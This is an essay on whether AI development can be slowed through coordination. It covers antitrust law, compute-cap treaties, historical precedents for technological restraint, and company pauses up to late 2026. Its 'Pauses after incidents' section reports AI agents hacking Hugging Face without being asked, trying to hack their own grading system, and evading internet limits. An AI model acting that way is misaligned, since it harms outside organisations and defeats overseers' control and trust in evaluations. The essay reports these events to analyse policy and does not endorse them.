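Coordinating a slowdown is easier because so few companies are at the frontier. The chief executives of the four biggest took only nine hours to endorse a slower pace in September 2026, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). If four companies each keep their word with probability 0.9, independently of one another, all four will do so about two times in three. But an endorsement commits a company to very little, and four companies can slow progress at the frontier only while nobody else can reach it.

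That may not last, because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing power. Carlsmith cites an estimate by Ho and colleagues that the amount needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, if the leading developers paused, a developer with a tenth of their computing power could catch up in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth could catch up in about four and a half. These efficiency gains would probably slow during a pause, since fewer people would be doing the research and they would have less computing power for experiments.

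### What antitrust law allows

Even companies that want to slow down together may break the law by agreeing to do so. In the United States, Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms, but they treat some kinds as illegal *per se*, meaning that no justification is considered. Agreements between competitors to limit output are normally illegal *per se*, and Felstead argues that a coordinated pause could be too.

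The legal risk depends on how the companies design the pause. Felstead considers a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer stops work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities, and other developers stop work on similar models until someone has dealt with the problem. If each company decides for itself under public pressure, there is no agreement and little legal risk. If each company signs a separate contract with the same auditor, the arrangement is easier to defend than a direct pact, but one company's failed test still holds back another company's product. A formal pact carries the most risk, because the commitments, notifications and penalties that would make a pause hold are also evidence of an agreement.

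AI developers who agree to slow down may not be able to defend the agreement against an antitrust claim by arguing that it protects the public. An American engineers' society defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous engineering, and the Supreme Court rejected the defence. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient when the possible harm is catastrophic. But a company's lawyers would still have to consider years of litigation, triple damages and lawsuits by individual states, which federal officials can't prevent.

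In September 2026, Amodei asked for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), was hostile to the general idea, saying that companies asking for new regulations and an antitrust exemption at the same time wanted protection from new competitors (The Indian Express, *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). By October, AI companies had approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown, according to Koenig's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (2026).

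Others think the companies need no antitrust exemption. Jonathan Kanter, who used to run the Justice Department's antitrust division, says the law does not prohibit legitimate cooperation on safety, according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company could address AI safety without waiting for an exemption, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026).

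Part of this disagreement comes from confusing sharing technical information with agreeing to slow down. A 2014 statement by the FTC and the Justice Department gives companies some assurance that they can lawfully share technical information, such as a warning about a security flaw, with competitors. Companies that agree on when to train their next models are limiting competition, and Mondaq cautions that the 2014 statement does not necessarily cover agreements about pace or release dates. So when an official says that safety cooperation is legal, it doesn't follow that a joint slowdown is legal. Lawyers were still debating the question in November 2026 in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026).

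Companies can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department intends to challenge a plan. Just Security warns that this often takes months, but ProMarket points out that the department issued such letters quickly during the Covid-19 pandemic, when medical suppliers wanted to work together. A favorable letter makes federal action less likely but doesn't rule it out.

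Felstead's cleanest solution is a law that requires developers to stop when their models reach specified capability levels. Companies that obey a law are not conspiring, so most of the antitrust problem disappears. A law would also bind any American company that refused to join a voluntary deal. UA.News reports that Amodei similarly argued in November 2026 that only legislation could make compliance widespread.

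Regulation could also favor large companies. Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the smaller AI company Cohere, objected to letting a few large companies write the rules under an antitrust waiver. His worry also applies to legislation if large companies shape it and only they can afford to comply. Having fewer developers might make restraint easier to coordinate, as the race model suggests, but those that remained would have more power.

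### Losing the lead

A national law does not bind developers abroad. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. They also think an agreement between the United States and China would need enforcement in other countries, where developers might otherwise catch up within a couple of years.

Losing the lead to a less careful developer can make the world less safe. Losing the lead can also affect who holds power afterwards. Carlsmith thinks safety advocates have been too quick to dismiss the idea that an authoritarian government could use advanced AI to gain permanent military and economic dominance. Someone who fears that outcome almost as much as extinction has a reason to keep racing even when the risk of an accident is high.

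The American lead over China may be less fragile than it looks, because Chinese companies have relied on American progress. They have used distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, and they can also copy methods that American companies have already shown to work. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* (late 2026) estimates that China is six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not follow so closely.

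On that estimate, the effect of a slowdown depends on its form. If American companies keep building models but release them six months later, Chinese companies have about six months' less material to learn from, and the gap may stay the same. If the United States limits the computing power its companies may use, it would lose part of its lead but probably not all of it, according to the article. Each improvement in AI requires several times more computing power than the last, so a company that gives up a large share of its computing power falls behind less than one might expect. China is also short of chips, which makes it harder for Chinese companies to catch up.

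The argument is weaker where Chinese companies can follow American ones without relying on public releases. The same article lists spies, published research and informal conversations as other ways they learn from American companies. A long halt in American development would also give Chinese companies time to work out for themselves what they used to copy.

An international agreement would avoid some of this loss. According to ABC News, Amodei ranked several possible agreements with authoritarian governments by difficulty. He thought a ban on narrow, obviously dangerous uses, such as producing biological weapons, was the most feasible. Joint testing of models before release would be harder, and a speed limit on AI systems that develop their own successors would be harder still. But he argued that a country would give up little strategic advantage by slowing from "extremely fast" progress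 to "only somewhat fast". That argument is more plausible if the country's rivals slow down too, so it depends on whether each side can check what the other is doing.

### Counting chips

Governments can check whether developers have slowed down because frontier AI requires thousands of specialised chips in large buildings that use a lot of electricity. The supply chain for the most advanced chips also depends on very few companies. Carlsmith names ASML, which makes chipmaking machines, and TSMC, which manufactures the chips. A government that monitors such suppliers can track new chips much more easily than new ideas.

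Draft treaties use this as their starting point. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) proposed a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development, with elements from nuclear and chemical weapons treaties. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published a more detailed draft in 2025.

The agreement bans training runs that use more than 10²⁴ calculations in total. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones need neither. The upper limit is strict, since DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from 2025, used about 4 × 10²⁴. The limit is deliberately cautious because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model.

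To enforce the limits, member states would find existing chips through company records, intelligence work, electricity use and inspections. Anyone with more computing power than 16 H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, would have to keep the hardware in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each performs roughly 10¹⁵ useful calculations a second, together they would take about two years to reach the upper limit but only a week to reach the lower one. The rule would therefore make it slow to train a banned model in secret, but a small group could still do an unapproved run above the lower limit.

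Inspectors would initially need physical access to the chips to check whether their owners are training new models or only running existing ones. Better built-in devices might later reduce the need for visits. Under the draft, members would first use export controls and sanctions against states that refuse to join. If those fail, members could disrupt dangerous projects by other means.

The draft also reduces the number of countries whose agreement is essential. It is meant for nearly every country to join, but only the United States and China would sit on the first executive council, and few states would have to approve a change. Scher and colleagues expect most other countries to follow if the two strongest insist. However, this arrangement gives each of the two an effective veto.

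### Hidden research and shared secrets

A limit on chips becomes weaker as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the calculations needed for a given capability fall by a factor of three each year. At that rate, holding capabilities constant would require lowering the 10²⁴ limit to about 10²² within roughly four years, and the 16-chip limit to less than one chip within three. A single breakthrough could weaken the limits more, and with less warning. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind current language models, alone reduced the calculations needed by a factor of seven.

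For this reason, their draft also restricts research that would lead to superintelligence or make violations harder to detect. Governments would monitor this research through interviews, intelligence and whistleblower protections. Scher and colleagues think this is practical because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.

Carlsmith is more doubtful. He expects a government to be fairly effective at banning research within its own borders, but to struggle to be sure that a rival state has no secret programme. If each side suspects the other of improving its methods in secret, each has a reason to do the same, and this secret research limits how long an agreement on chips can last. Surveillance thorough enough to rule out such research would itself be frightening. He still thinks a large coalition could be reasonably confident of preventing world-threatening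 AI for at least a few years by controlling computing power, but he is much less confident about decades.

A treaty that allowed safe development to continue could also expose companies' methods to rival states. Within one country, a company can show a neutral regulator why its next model is safe without revealing its methods to competitors. An international regulator would employ people from rival states, and the United States might reasonably assume that anything they saw would reach China, where it could speed up any secret project. Banning all further development would avoid this risk, but it could also block the experiments on advanced models that alignment researchers need.

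Finally, a government can break an agreement openly by expelling the inspectors. Carlsmith suggests that countries could build approved data centres in places where others could attack them if the agreement failed. That might discourage a breach, but it could also turn a dispute about AI into a war between major powers.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for their agreement did not exist in 2025. They propose reaching it in stages, starting with transparency and confidence-building measures that require smaller concessions from governments. In a stag hunt, these steps can be useful even if they don't slow AI development themselves, because they give each side some evidence of whether the other keeps its word.

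## Have people given up profitable technologies before?

An agreement to slow AI would require companies and governments to give up a great deal of money and power. Grace argues that people hold back from valuable technologies more often than they notice. For example, American regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the bacterium kills about 500,000 people a year. Her list also includes nuclear energy, human cloning and several kinds of weapons. These cases show that restraint is possible, but in most of them people gave up much less than AI developers would in a slowdown.

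### The Montreal Protocol

Manufacturers once used chemicals called chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators, aerosol sprays and insulating foam. In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs could destroy the ozone high in the atmosphere that protects people from ultraviolet radiation, a cause of skin cancer. In 1987, governments meeting in Montreal agreed to halve CFC use by 1998, and in 1990 they agreed to end it. By 2007, emissions of ozone-depleting chemicals had fallen by more than 95 percent (Sunstein, 2007, *Of Montreal and Kyoto*).

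The United States had good reason to cut CFCs whatever other countries did. Its Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the Montreal Protocol would cost the country $21 billion and bring it $3,575 billion in benefits, mainly by preventing illness. If the United States had made the same cuts alone, the benefits would still have been 65 times the cost. Sunstein concludes that this was not a prisoner's dilemma, because key countries gained from cutting CFCs even if others didn't cut theirs. The agency may have overestimated the benefits, but American officials believed that they far exceeded the cost.

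Sunstein contrasts this with the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 agreement to limit greenhouse gases. Influential studies suggested that Kyoto would cost the United States more than the country would gain, even if every party complied, and the United States stayed out. Someone who expects superintelligence to kill everyone would see an AI slowdown as in their country's interest, like Montreal, while someone who mainly expects superintelligence to make their country rich would see a slowdown as a net loss, like Kyoto.

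The producers also had less to lose than they claimed. In 1975, a spokesman for DuPont, the largest of them, estimated that industries connected with CFCs contributed $8 billion a year to the American economy. But CFCs themselves were not very profitable by the 1980s, as Maxwell and Briscoe (1997) explain in *There's Money in the Air*. DuPont expected substitutes to sell for 5 to 10 times as much, and thought it could make them better than most competitors could. Customers would not pay the higher price while they could still buy CFCs, so DuPont needed governments to limit the supply. In 1986, it publicly supported an international limit.

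DuPont identified the leading substitute for CFCs in 1976 and patented a way to make it in 1980, according to Dialogue Earth. But it stopped funding research on alternatives when political pressure eased in the early 1980s. Alignment research could similarly provide a substitute for dangerous AI systems. If researchers learned to build safe systems that were almost as useful, companies would give up less by agreeing not to build the dangerous ones. A credible threat of regulation might also persuade companies to fund that research.

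The United States banned most CFC aerosols in 1978 while European governments did not, and Maxwell and Briscoe report that American manufacturers lost about 20 percent of the world market as a result. The Montreal Protocol therefore restricted trade in CFCs with countries that did not join. According to the Centre for Public Impact's *The Montreal Protocol*, this was meant to stop producers from moving their factories to those countries. Poorer countries got ten extra years to comply and a fund that started with $400 million.

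Scientists can detect illegal production of some banned chemicals by sampling the air. In 2018, they reported that the decline of one of these, CFC-11, had slowed after 2012. The next year, Sunyoung Park and colleagues traced some of the emissions to eastern China, according to Science News' *Emissions of a banned ozone-destroying chemical have been traced to China* (2019). The University of Bristol says Chinese authorities reported arrests and the demolition of factories. By 2019, emissions were back to their earlier level. Enforcement worked, but it took about six years from when the decline slowed. AI can change enormously in that time, and other countries can't detect a secret training run by sampling the air.

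The protocol has otherwise held for almost four decades. Unusual weather made the 2026 ozone hole the largest in ten years, but ABC Audio's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026) reports that US government scientists still think the long-term recovery is on track.

### The recombinant DNA moratorium

In July 1974, a group of leading American biologists headed by Paul Berg asked colleagues everywhere to stop certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which scientists make by joining DNA from different organisms. They worried that a bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus, for example, might escape and infect people. As far as anyone knows, researchers complied. In February 1975, about 140 people met at Asilomar, in California, and replaced the halt with safety rules that required stricter precautions for riskier experiments and still prohibited a few.

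The halt lasted seven months, and laboratories gave up very little by observing it. No company was selling anything made with the technique, so a laboratory that waited lost some time and perhaps the credit for a discovery. Few laboratories could do the experiments, and a scientist who defied the halt could not publish the results without admitting it. Researchers could also make many experiments safer by using weakened bacteria that would not survive outside the laboratory.

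The biologists acted before an industry had grown up around their work. In *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, AI Impacts, the research group that Grace co-founded, doubts that scientists could now do the same for AI, since many people have already invested their careers in it. The article also describes how quickly a scientific norm can weaken. For decades, climate scientists avoided research on geoengineering (deliberately changing the climate to counter global warming). In 2006 the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo, and within two years the number of papers had risen more than twentyfold.

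### Nuclear tests and the spread of nuclear weapons

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped testing nuclear weapons in 1958 while they negotiated a ban. The Soviet Union resumed in September 1961, and the United States followed within weeks. In 1963, the three governments signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which prohibits tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, had called for a halt to testing nine years earlier.

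The 1963 test ban treaty left out underground tests because the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on how to check them. Other countries could detect fallout from an atmospheric test thousands of miles away, but they could mistake a small underground explosion for an earthquake. The United States wanted seven inspections a year on Soviet territory, and the Soviet Union would accept only three. Both countries then tested underground, and each carried out more tests after 1963 than before. The treaty reduced fallout, but it did little to stop either country from developing new weapons.

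In the same way, a limit on large training runs could push AI companies towards better algorithms, which inspectors cannot easily see.

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons promised never to acquire them, although the five countries that had already tested one could keep theirs. Members got access to civilian nuclear technology in return, and many American allies relied on American weapons for protection. In 1963, President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine have them today. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty, and North Korea joined and then left.

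International inspectors check what members do with uranium and plutonium, much as AI inspectors would check what developers do with chips. But inspections can miss a determined cheat. Iraq was a member and accepted inspections, yet it hid a large weapons programme until after its defeat in the 1991 Gulf War.

The treaty is the best precedent for persuading governments to give up something that many of them really want. But it stopped other countries from catching up and let the leaders continue, whereas a slowdown of frontier AI has to restrain the leaders. AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* argues that preventing an innovation is much easier than preventing an existing technology from spreading. This is a reason for optimism, because nobody has designs for a superintelligence that a rival could copy. That advantage shrinks as developers gain more of the necessary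 skills from each new model and governments see more of the benefits.

### The Biological Weapons Convention

Britain proposed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1968, and President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme the next year. In 1972, the United States, the Soviet Union and many other countries signed the convention, which bans developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons. The United States gave up little, because it already had nuclear weapons and its officials doubted that biological weapons would be useful in a war.

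The convention provided for no inspectors. After signing it in 1972, the Soviet Union expanded a secret programme that came to employ tens of thousands of people, many of them at institutes that officially did civilian research. In 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments were suspicious, but they learned the programme's size only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of its institutes, defected in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

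Ken Alibek, another former leader of the programme, later said he had believed the Americans were cheating too. If his colleagues shared that belief, their suspicion helped break the agreement, as it can in a stag hunt. Inspections might have exposed the Soviet cheating and also reassured the Soviets that the Americans were complying.

Frontier AI is easier to monitor for now, because a data centre with thousands of chips is harder to disguise than a laboratory that could plausibly be making vaccines.

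### Nuclear power and human cloning

Some countries have given up nuclear power, and others have made it too expensive to expand. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) describes how the United States added safety rules, sometimes while reactors were already under construction. Reactors begun in the late 1970s cost nine times as much as those begun in the 1960s. AI Impacts estimates that, under better rules, producing a fifth of American electricity from nuclear power instead of coal would save $16 billion a year, about 4 percent of what Americans spend on electricity. Compared with natural gas, nuclear power would save almost nothing.

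AI Impacts cites an estimate that shutting down half of Germany's reactors caused 1,100 extra deaths a year from air pollution and added $1.6 billion a year to the cost of running its power system. So voters and governments sometimes accept substantial harm and expense to avoid a technology that frightens them. But each country could decide for itself, and France went on to produce 70 percent of its electricity from nuclear power. AI Impacts points out that such partial success may not be enough for AI, since one powerful system could endanger the whole world.

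Work on human cloning has come closer to stopping worldwide. Many governments moved to ban it after Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly, a cloned sheep, in 1997. Grace notes that countries barely pursue cloning or the genetic modification of people, even without explicitly coordinating. China imprisoned a scientist who edited the genes of babies. AI Impacts has not investigated these cases in detail, and it is hard to say how much anyone has lost by not cloning people.

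### How frontier AI compares

The table compares these cases with frontier AI. "Time to agree" is the time from an early warning or proposal to the main agreement or ban.

| Case | What people gave up | Who had to agree | How others could detect violations | Substitute | Time to agree | How long it held |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone-depleting chemicals | A business with low profits; $21 billion in estimated American costs | A few large producers and, in time, every country | Air samples, sometimes years later | Yes, other chemicals | 13 years | Since 1987, with some illegal production |
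| Recombinant DNA | A few months of research | A small number of laboratories | Publications and word of mouth | Partly, weakened bacteria | About 1 year | 7 months, then safety rules |
| Nuclear tests above ground | Little | Three governments at first | Radioactive fallout | Yes, underground tests | 9 years | Since 1963 among members |
| Spread of nuclear weapons | Military power | Nearly every country | Inspections and intelligence | Partly, protection by allies | About 7 years | Since 1970, though four countries outside it have weapons |
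| Biological weapons | Weapons of doubtful use | Two superpowers, then most countries | Mainly defectors and accidents | Yes, nuclear weapons | 4 years | The Soviet Union violated it from the start |
| Human cloning | Unknown, probably little | Each country separately | Publicity or informants | Yes, other fertility treatments | Months in some countries | Since the late 1990s |
| Nuclear power | Up to $16 billion a year in direct American savings | Each country separately | Power plants are easy to see | Yes, coal, gas and renewables | Months in Germany, years in the United States | Decades in some countries, never in France |
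| Frontier AI | Growth in an industry that spends hundreds of billions of dollars a year; military power | About four leading companies and two governments, but more as costs fall | Large data centres are visible, research mostly is not | Partly, existing or narrower AI | No binding agreement yet | Unknown |

Compared with the other technologies in the table, frontier AI has few developers and its development is, for now, relatively easy to detect, but giving it up would cost more and there are no good substitutes. DuPont could sell a different refrigerant to the same customers, but a company that hopes to automate most human work has no safer product that would earn as much. The closest case in the table is the spread of nuclear weapons. The stakes were also high, but the most powerful countries were enforcing a rule that mostly restrained others.

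### A short pause or a lasting ban?

Matthew Barnett's *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* divides moratoriums into those that soon ended and those that became lasting bans. It puts the recombinant DNA halt in the first group, and nuclear testing and human cloning in the second. Nuclear testing does not fit neatly there, because the 1958 halt collapsed in less than three years and governments had to negotiate again to reach a treaty.

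Even a short pause could be valuable. Seven more months would give a field of 600 alignment researchers 350 researcher-years of work, the same amount that 70 extra researchers would do in five years. This assumes that the pause delayed dangerous AI by the full seven months. The gain would be smaller if developers spent the pause preparing to train faster afterwards.

Barnett is unsure whether a brief pause would be worthwhile, but he thinks an indefinite one would probably do more harm than good. In 2023, he estimated a 10 to 50 percent chance that legal restrictions with no fixed end would delay the spread of advanced AI by more than ten years. His example of how this could happen is Germany, which halted part of its nuclear industry for three months after the 2011 Fukushima accident and then decided to close all of it. He expects an AI pause to continue by default if companies must prove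 that their systems are safe, because nobody knows how to prove that. Governments might also be afraid to let companies use, all at once, the computer chips that had accumulated during the pause.

The German example is weaker than it looks because, according to AI Impacts, an earlier government had already decided to phase out nuclear power, and the country had a strong anti-nuclear movement long before Fukushima. A temporary halt gave these existing opponents an opportunity. The recombinant DNA halt ended quickly in part because its organisers planned a meeting to decide what should replace it.

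Barnett's worry about enforcement is harder to answer. He compares breaking an AI ban to becoming a tax haven. Tax havens persist despite international efforts because countries can gain by becoming one, and a country that broke an AI ban might gain far more. He also estimates that if a ban raised the cost of computer hardware by 1,000 percent, ordinary progress could bring it back down within about a decade. A ban strict enough to stop chip development would slow that decline, but governments would also need to prevent the development of better training methods. Barnett thinks that sustaining a ban for more than a few decades could require a global police state.

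People who want more time for alignment research should prefer standing rules that developers can realistically meet, as Carlsmith proposes, though those who think people should never build superintelligence will want a lasting ban anyway. Asilomar is the best model for such rules, but the biologists had an easier task because they could match each kind of experiment to a level of laboratory containment. Nobody has an equally good way to decide which precautions make an advanced AI system safe.

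### Can we infer a success rate?

These examples are a biased sample because AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* deliberately collects cases in which people held back, and so leaves out most attempts that failed. In 1946, the United States proposed putting dangerous nuclear work under an international authority, but the Soviet Union rejected the plan. In 1899, governments meeting at The Hague agreed not to use projectiles that spread poisonous gas, but Germany released chlorine from cylinders in 1915, and both sides were soon firing gas shells. Many smaller campaigns probably left no trace. If the records show ten successes and ten failures, the success rate appears to be 50 percent, but if another 180 failures are missing, the true rate is 5 percent.

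Some apparent successes may also involve technologies that few people wanted. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists airships as a plausible but uninvestigated case, but aeroplanes may have been better. Grace wonders whether some banned weapons "just aren't useful", which fits the American decision on biological weapons.

A technology can also be very valuable to society without tempting any company to pursue it. Deliberately infecting volunteers to test Covid-19 vaccines might have saved thousands of lives by making the vaccines available sooner, but the manufacturers could not have collected most of that benefit. AI Impacts considers this gap between social value and company profit its biggest reason to doubt that the technologies in its cases were strongly tempting. AI companies, by contrast, expect to collect much of the value of their products.

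Even a complete list of cases would not give one clear success rate. The Partial Test Ban Treaty reduced fallout but did not stop the development of new weapons, so whether it counts as a success depends on the goal. Campaigners also would not be responsible for every success. Many countries cut CFCs sooner and by more than the Montreal Protocol required, so some of the reduction would probably have happened without a treaty.

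The cases show that restraint sometimes works, and they suggest that it works more often when people give up little, when substitutes exist and when outsiders can detect cheating. They don't show how much a campaign would raise the chance of a delay, which is needed to judge whether campaigning is worthwhile. Suppose that 100 average researchers leave a field of 600 for a year to campaign for a one-year delay. If the field's output is proportional to its size, they break even by raising the chance of that delay by one in six. If doubling the field would multiply its output by only 1.41, one in twelve is enough. The precedents are compatible with an increase well above either figure or close to zero.

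## What have attempts to slow AI development achieved since 2023?

Since 2023, campaigners have called for pauses, a few companies have paused, and the American and Chinese governments have begun to discuss AI safety. Most of the delay so far has come from companies acting alone, often after one of their own systems did something alarming.

### The six-month pause nobody took

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from technology, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. Its signatories asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. They wanted a pause that outsiders could verify, and wanted governments to impose one if the companies would not. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.

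No leading developer stopped. Google said in May that it was training its next large model, Gemini. Elon Musk, who had signed the letter, announced his own AI company in July. Altman said in April that OpenAI was not yet training GPT-5, but he also criticised the letter, so this was hardly a concession to it. No government imposed a moratorium either. Signing required almost nothing of people, and they had no way to penalise a company that ignored them.

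Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argues that a pause made little sense in 2023 because researchers could not have used the time. That year's models could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree. He compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This is a good argument about experiments, but the signatories also wanted laboratories and outside experts to spend the six months agreeing on shared safety rules. That work did not need better models, and companies were still proposing such rules in late 2026.

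OpenAI leaders Altman, Brockman and Sutskever argued in *Governance of superintelligence* in May 2023 that stopping superintelligence would require something like global surveillance, and that even this might fail. By 2026, two of the three were proposing limits on superintelligence.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

In its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic sorted models into levels of danger and committed to delay or weaken a model if it could not put the safeguards for that level in place.

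In February 2025, Anthropic's safety staff warned that Claude 3.7 Sonnet might help people make biological weapons. Amodei delayed the release for almost a week for testing, although rivals were about to launch their own models and he was closing a funding round that valued the company at more than $61 billion. The team concluded that the model was less dangerous than they had feared, according to Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025).

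A year later, Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped its promise to pause whenever its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. In Carlsmith's terms, Anthropic was still willing to burn a lead, by pausing while well ahead, but not to drop out of the race.

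Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June that year, and Amodei later wrote that this had probably lost the company "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. The delay, one of Anthropic's longest known, began in the same month that the company weakened its written promise. This is only one case, but it suggests that a company's competitive position may predict its behaviour better than its policy documents do.

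### Asking for the means to slow down

By July 2026, many of the people asking for government help worked at the AI companies. The signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta AI's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI research, in case the world needed them, but did not ask anyone to pause.

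Signatories did not have to give anything up, and the statement did not stop any AI development. John Schulman, chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines, said he signed because the statement helped establish common knowledge that coordination might be necessary. That has some value if the race is a stag hunt, because senior staff at Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic could now see one another's names on the same request.

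The AI Futures Project argued that the American government could already, with little preparation, limit how fast American companies develop AI. If so, the United States lacks only the political will to slow its own companies, and new tools matter mainly for checking on other countries.

### Pauses after incidents

The pauses of August and September 2026 followed a series of accidents. During a cybersecurity test in July, a large group of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, though nobody had asked them to attack it. Amodei writes that the agents also tried to hack the system grading their performance.

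OpenAI then paused part of its reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI says it kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. It began releasing a new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, six days later.

OpenAI announced a much wider pause after an agent in training got round the limits on its internet access in September, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that the company later said the pause had come at a "real competitive cost", and that it was making such decisions without knowing whether rivals followed comparable standards.

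The table lists the main pauses that OpenAI and Anthropic have disclosed.

| Company and date | What stopped | How long | What continued | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February 2025 | Release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Almost a week | Other development | Staff warned about biological weapons |
| Anthropic, February to June 2026 | Release of Mythos | About four months | Other development | The company's own choice |
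| OpenAI, August 2026 | Reinforcement learning for models it meant to release | Two weeks, longer for the largest run | Preparations to release Astra | The Hugging Face attack |
| Anthropic, August 2026 | Outside cybersecurity tests and riskier kinds of training | Several weeks | Less risky training | Its own models had broken into outside organisations during tests |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | Training, testing and tool use for its most capable models | No fixed length | Work on less capable models | An agent evaded internet limits |
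| Anthropic, November 2026 | Pre-training of its next model | At least six weeks | Smaller experiments and existing products | Security and alignment, with no incident |

In each case, the company decided for itself when to stop and resume. No regulator had ordered it to stop, and no rival had agreed to stop at the same time.

A pause after an accident is weak evidence that campaigning works, because a company has its own reasons to stop and repair a system that has just attacked someone. Campaigners may still have helped, for example by training the safety staff who investigated. But crediting them with the whole delay would overstate what one more advocate would achieve.

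The accidents contributed even to the delay of November 2026, which Anthropic says no incident caused. Amodei wrote in September that the Hugging Face attack and the speed at which AI was now helping to build its successors had convinced him to slow down. Larsen and colleagues had hoped in 2022 that demonstrations of models misbehaving would make laboratories more willing to wait. The attack seems to have had that effect on Amodei, although nobody staged it as a demonstration.

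### Endorsements, an accord and a hotline

Pachocki wrote in early September that he expected laboratories to slow down voluntarily, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Top Scientist Urges ‘Extreme Caution’ With Pace of AI* (2026). Amodei published his plan on 12 September. He proposed that each frontier company give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, and that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Democratic governments would then seek agreements with authoritarian ones. He thought "an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the danger if researchers used it to advance alignment.

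Altman and Musk endorsed a slower pace within hours, but no one promised to slow down. Anthropic committed only to the outside evaluators, and ABC News reports that Altman said OpenAI would follow. Evaluators do not slow a company down, though they could make it possible to check a later agreement. OpenAI also postponed its initial public offering that year while it worked on safety.

According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Anthropic let the nonprofit METR review its internal data and interview its staff, and by November METR had estimated that the company was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because of help from AI. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, calls the promise of access excellent but argues that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has fully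 kept it. Both have intellectual property to protect, so giving outsiders everything an employee can see turned out to be difficult and awkward.

On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies accepted internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary, so no court can enforce it. Its measures cover how companies supervise their work, and no company had to delay a model to sign.

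The United States and China had agreed a few days earlier to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold further talks, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to ‘super intelligence’ dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Neither government agreed to limit its own AI development. The channel could still help keep an accident from becoming a confrontation, and regular talks are the sort of small first step Scher and colleagues recommend.

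Meanwhile, other companies continued to release models. Google introduced four versions of Gemini 4 between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile commentary on Amodei's plans.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) described the steps Anthropic had taken and proposed a law that would require more of everyone. Amodei still called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build it first, its benefits are great, and he believes companies can build it safely.

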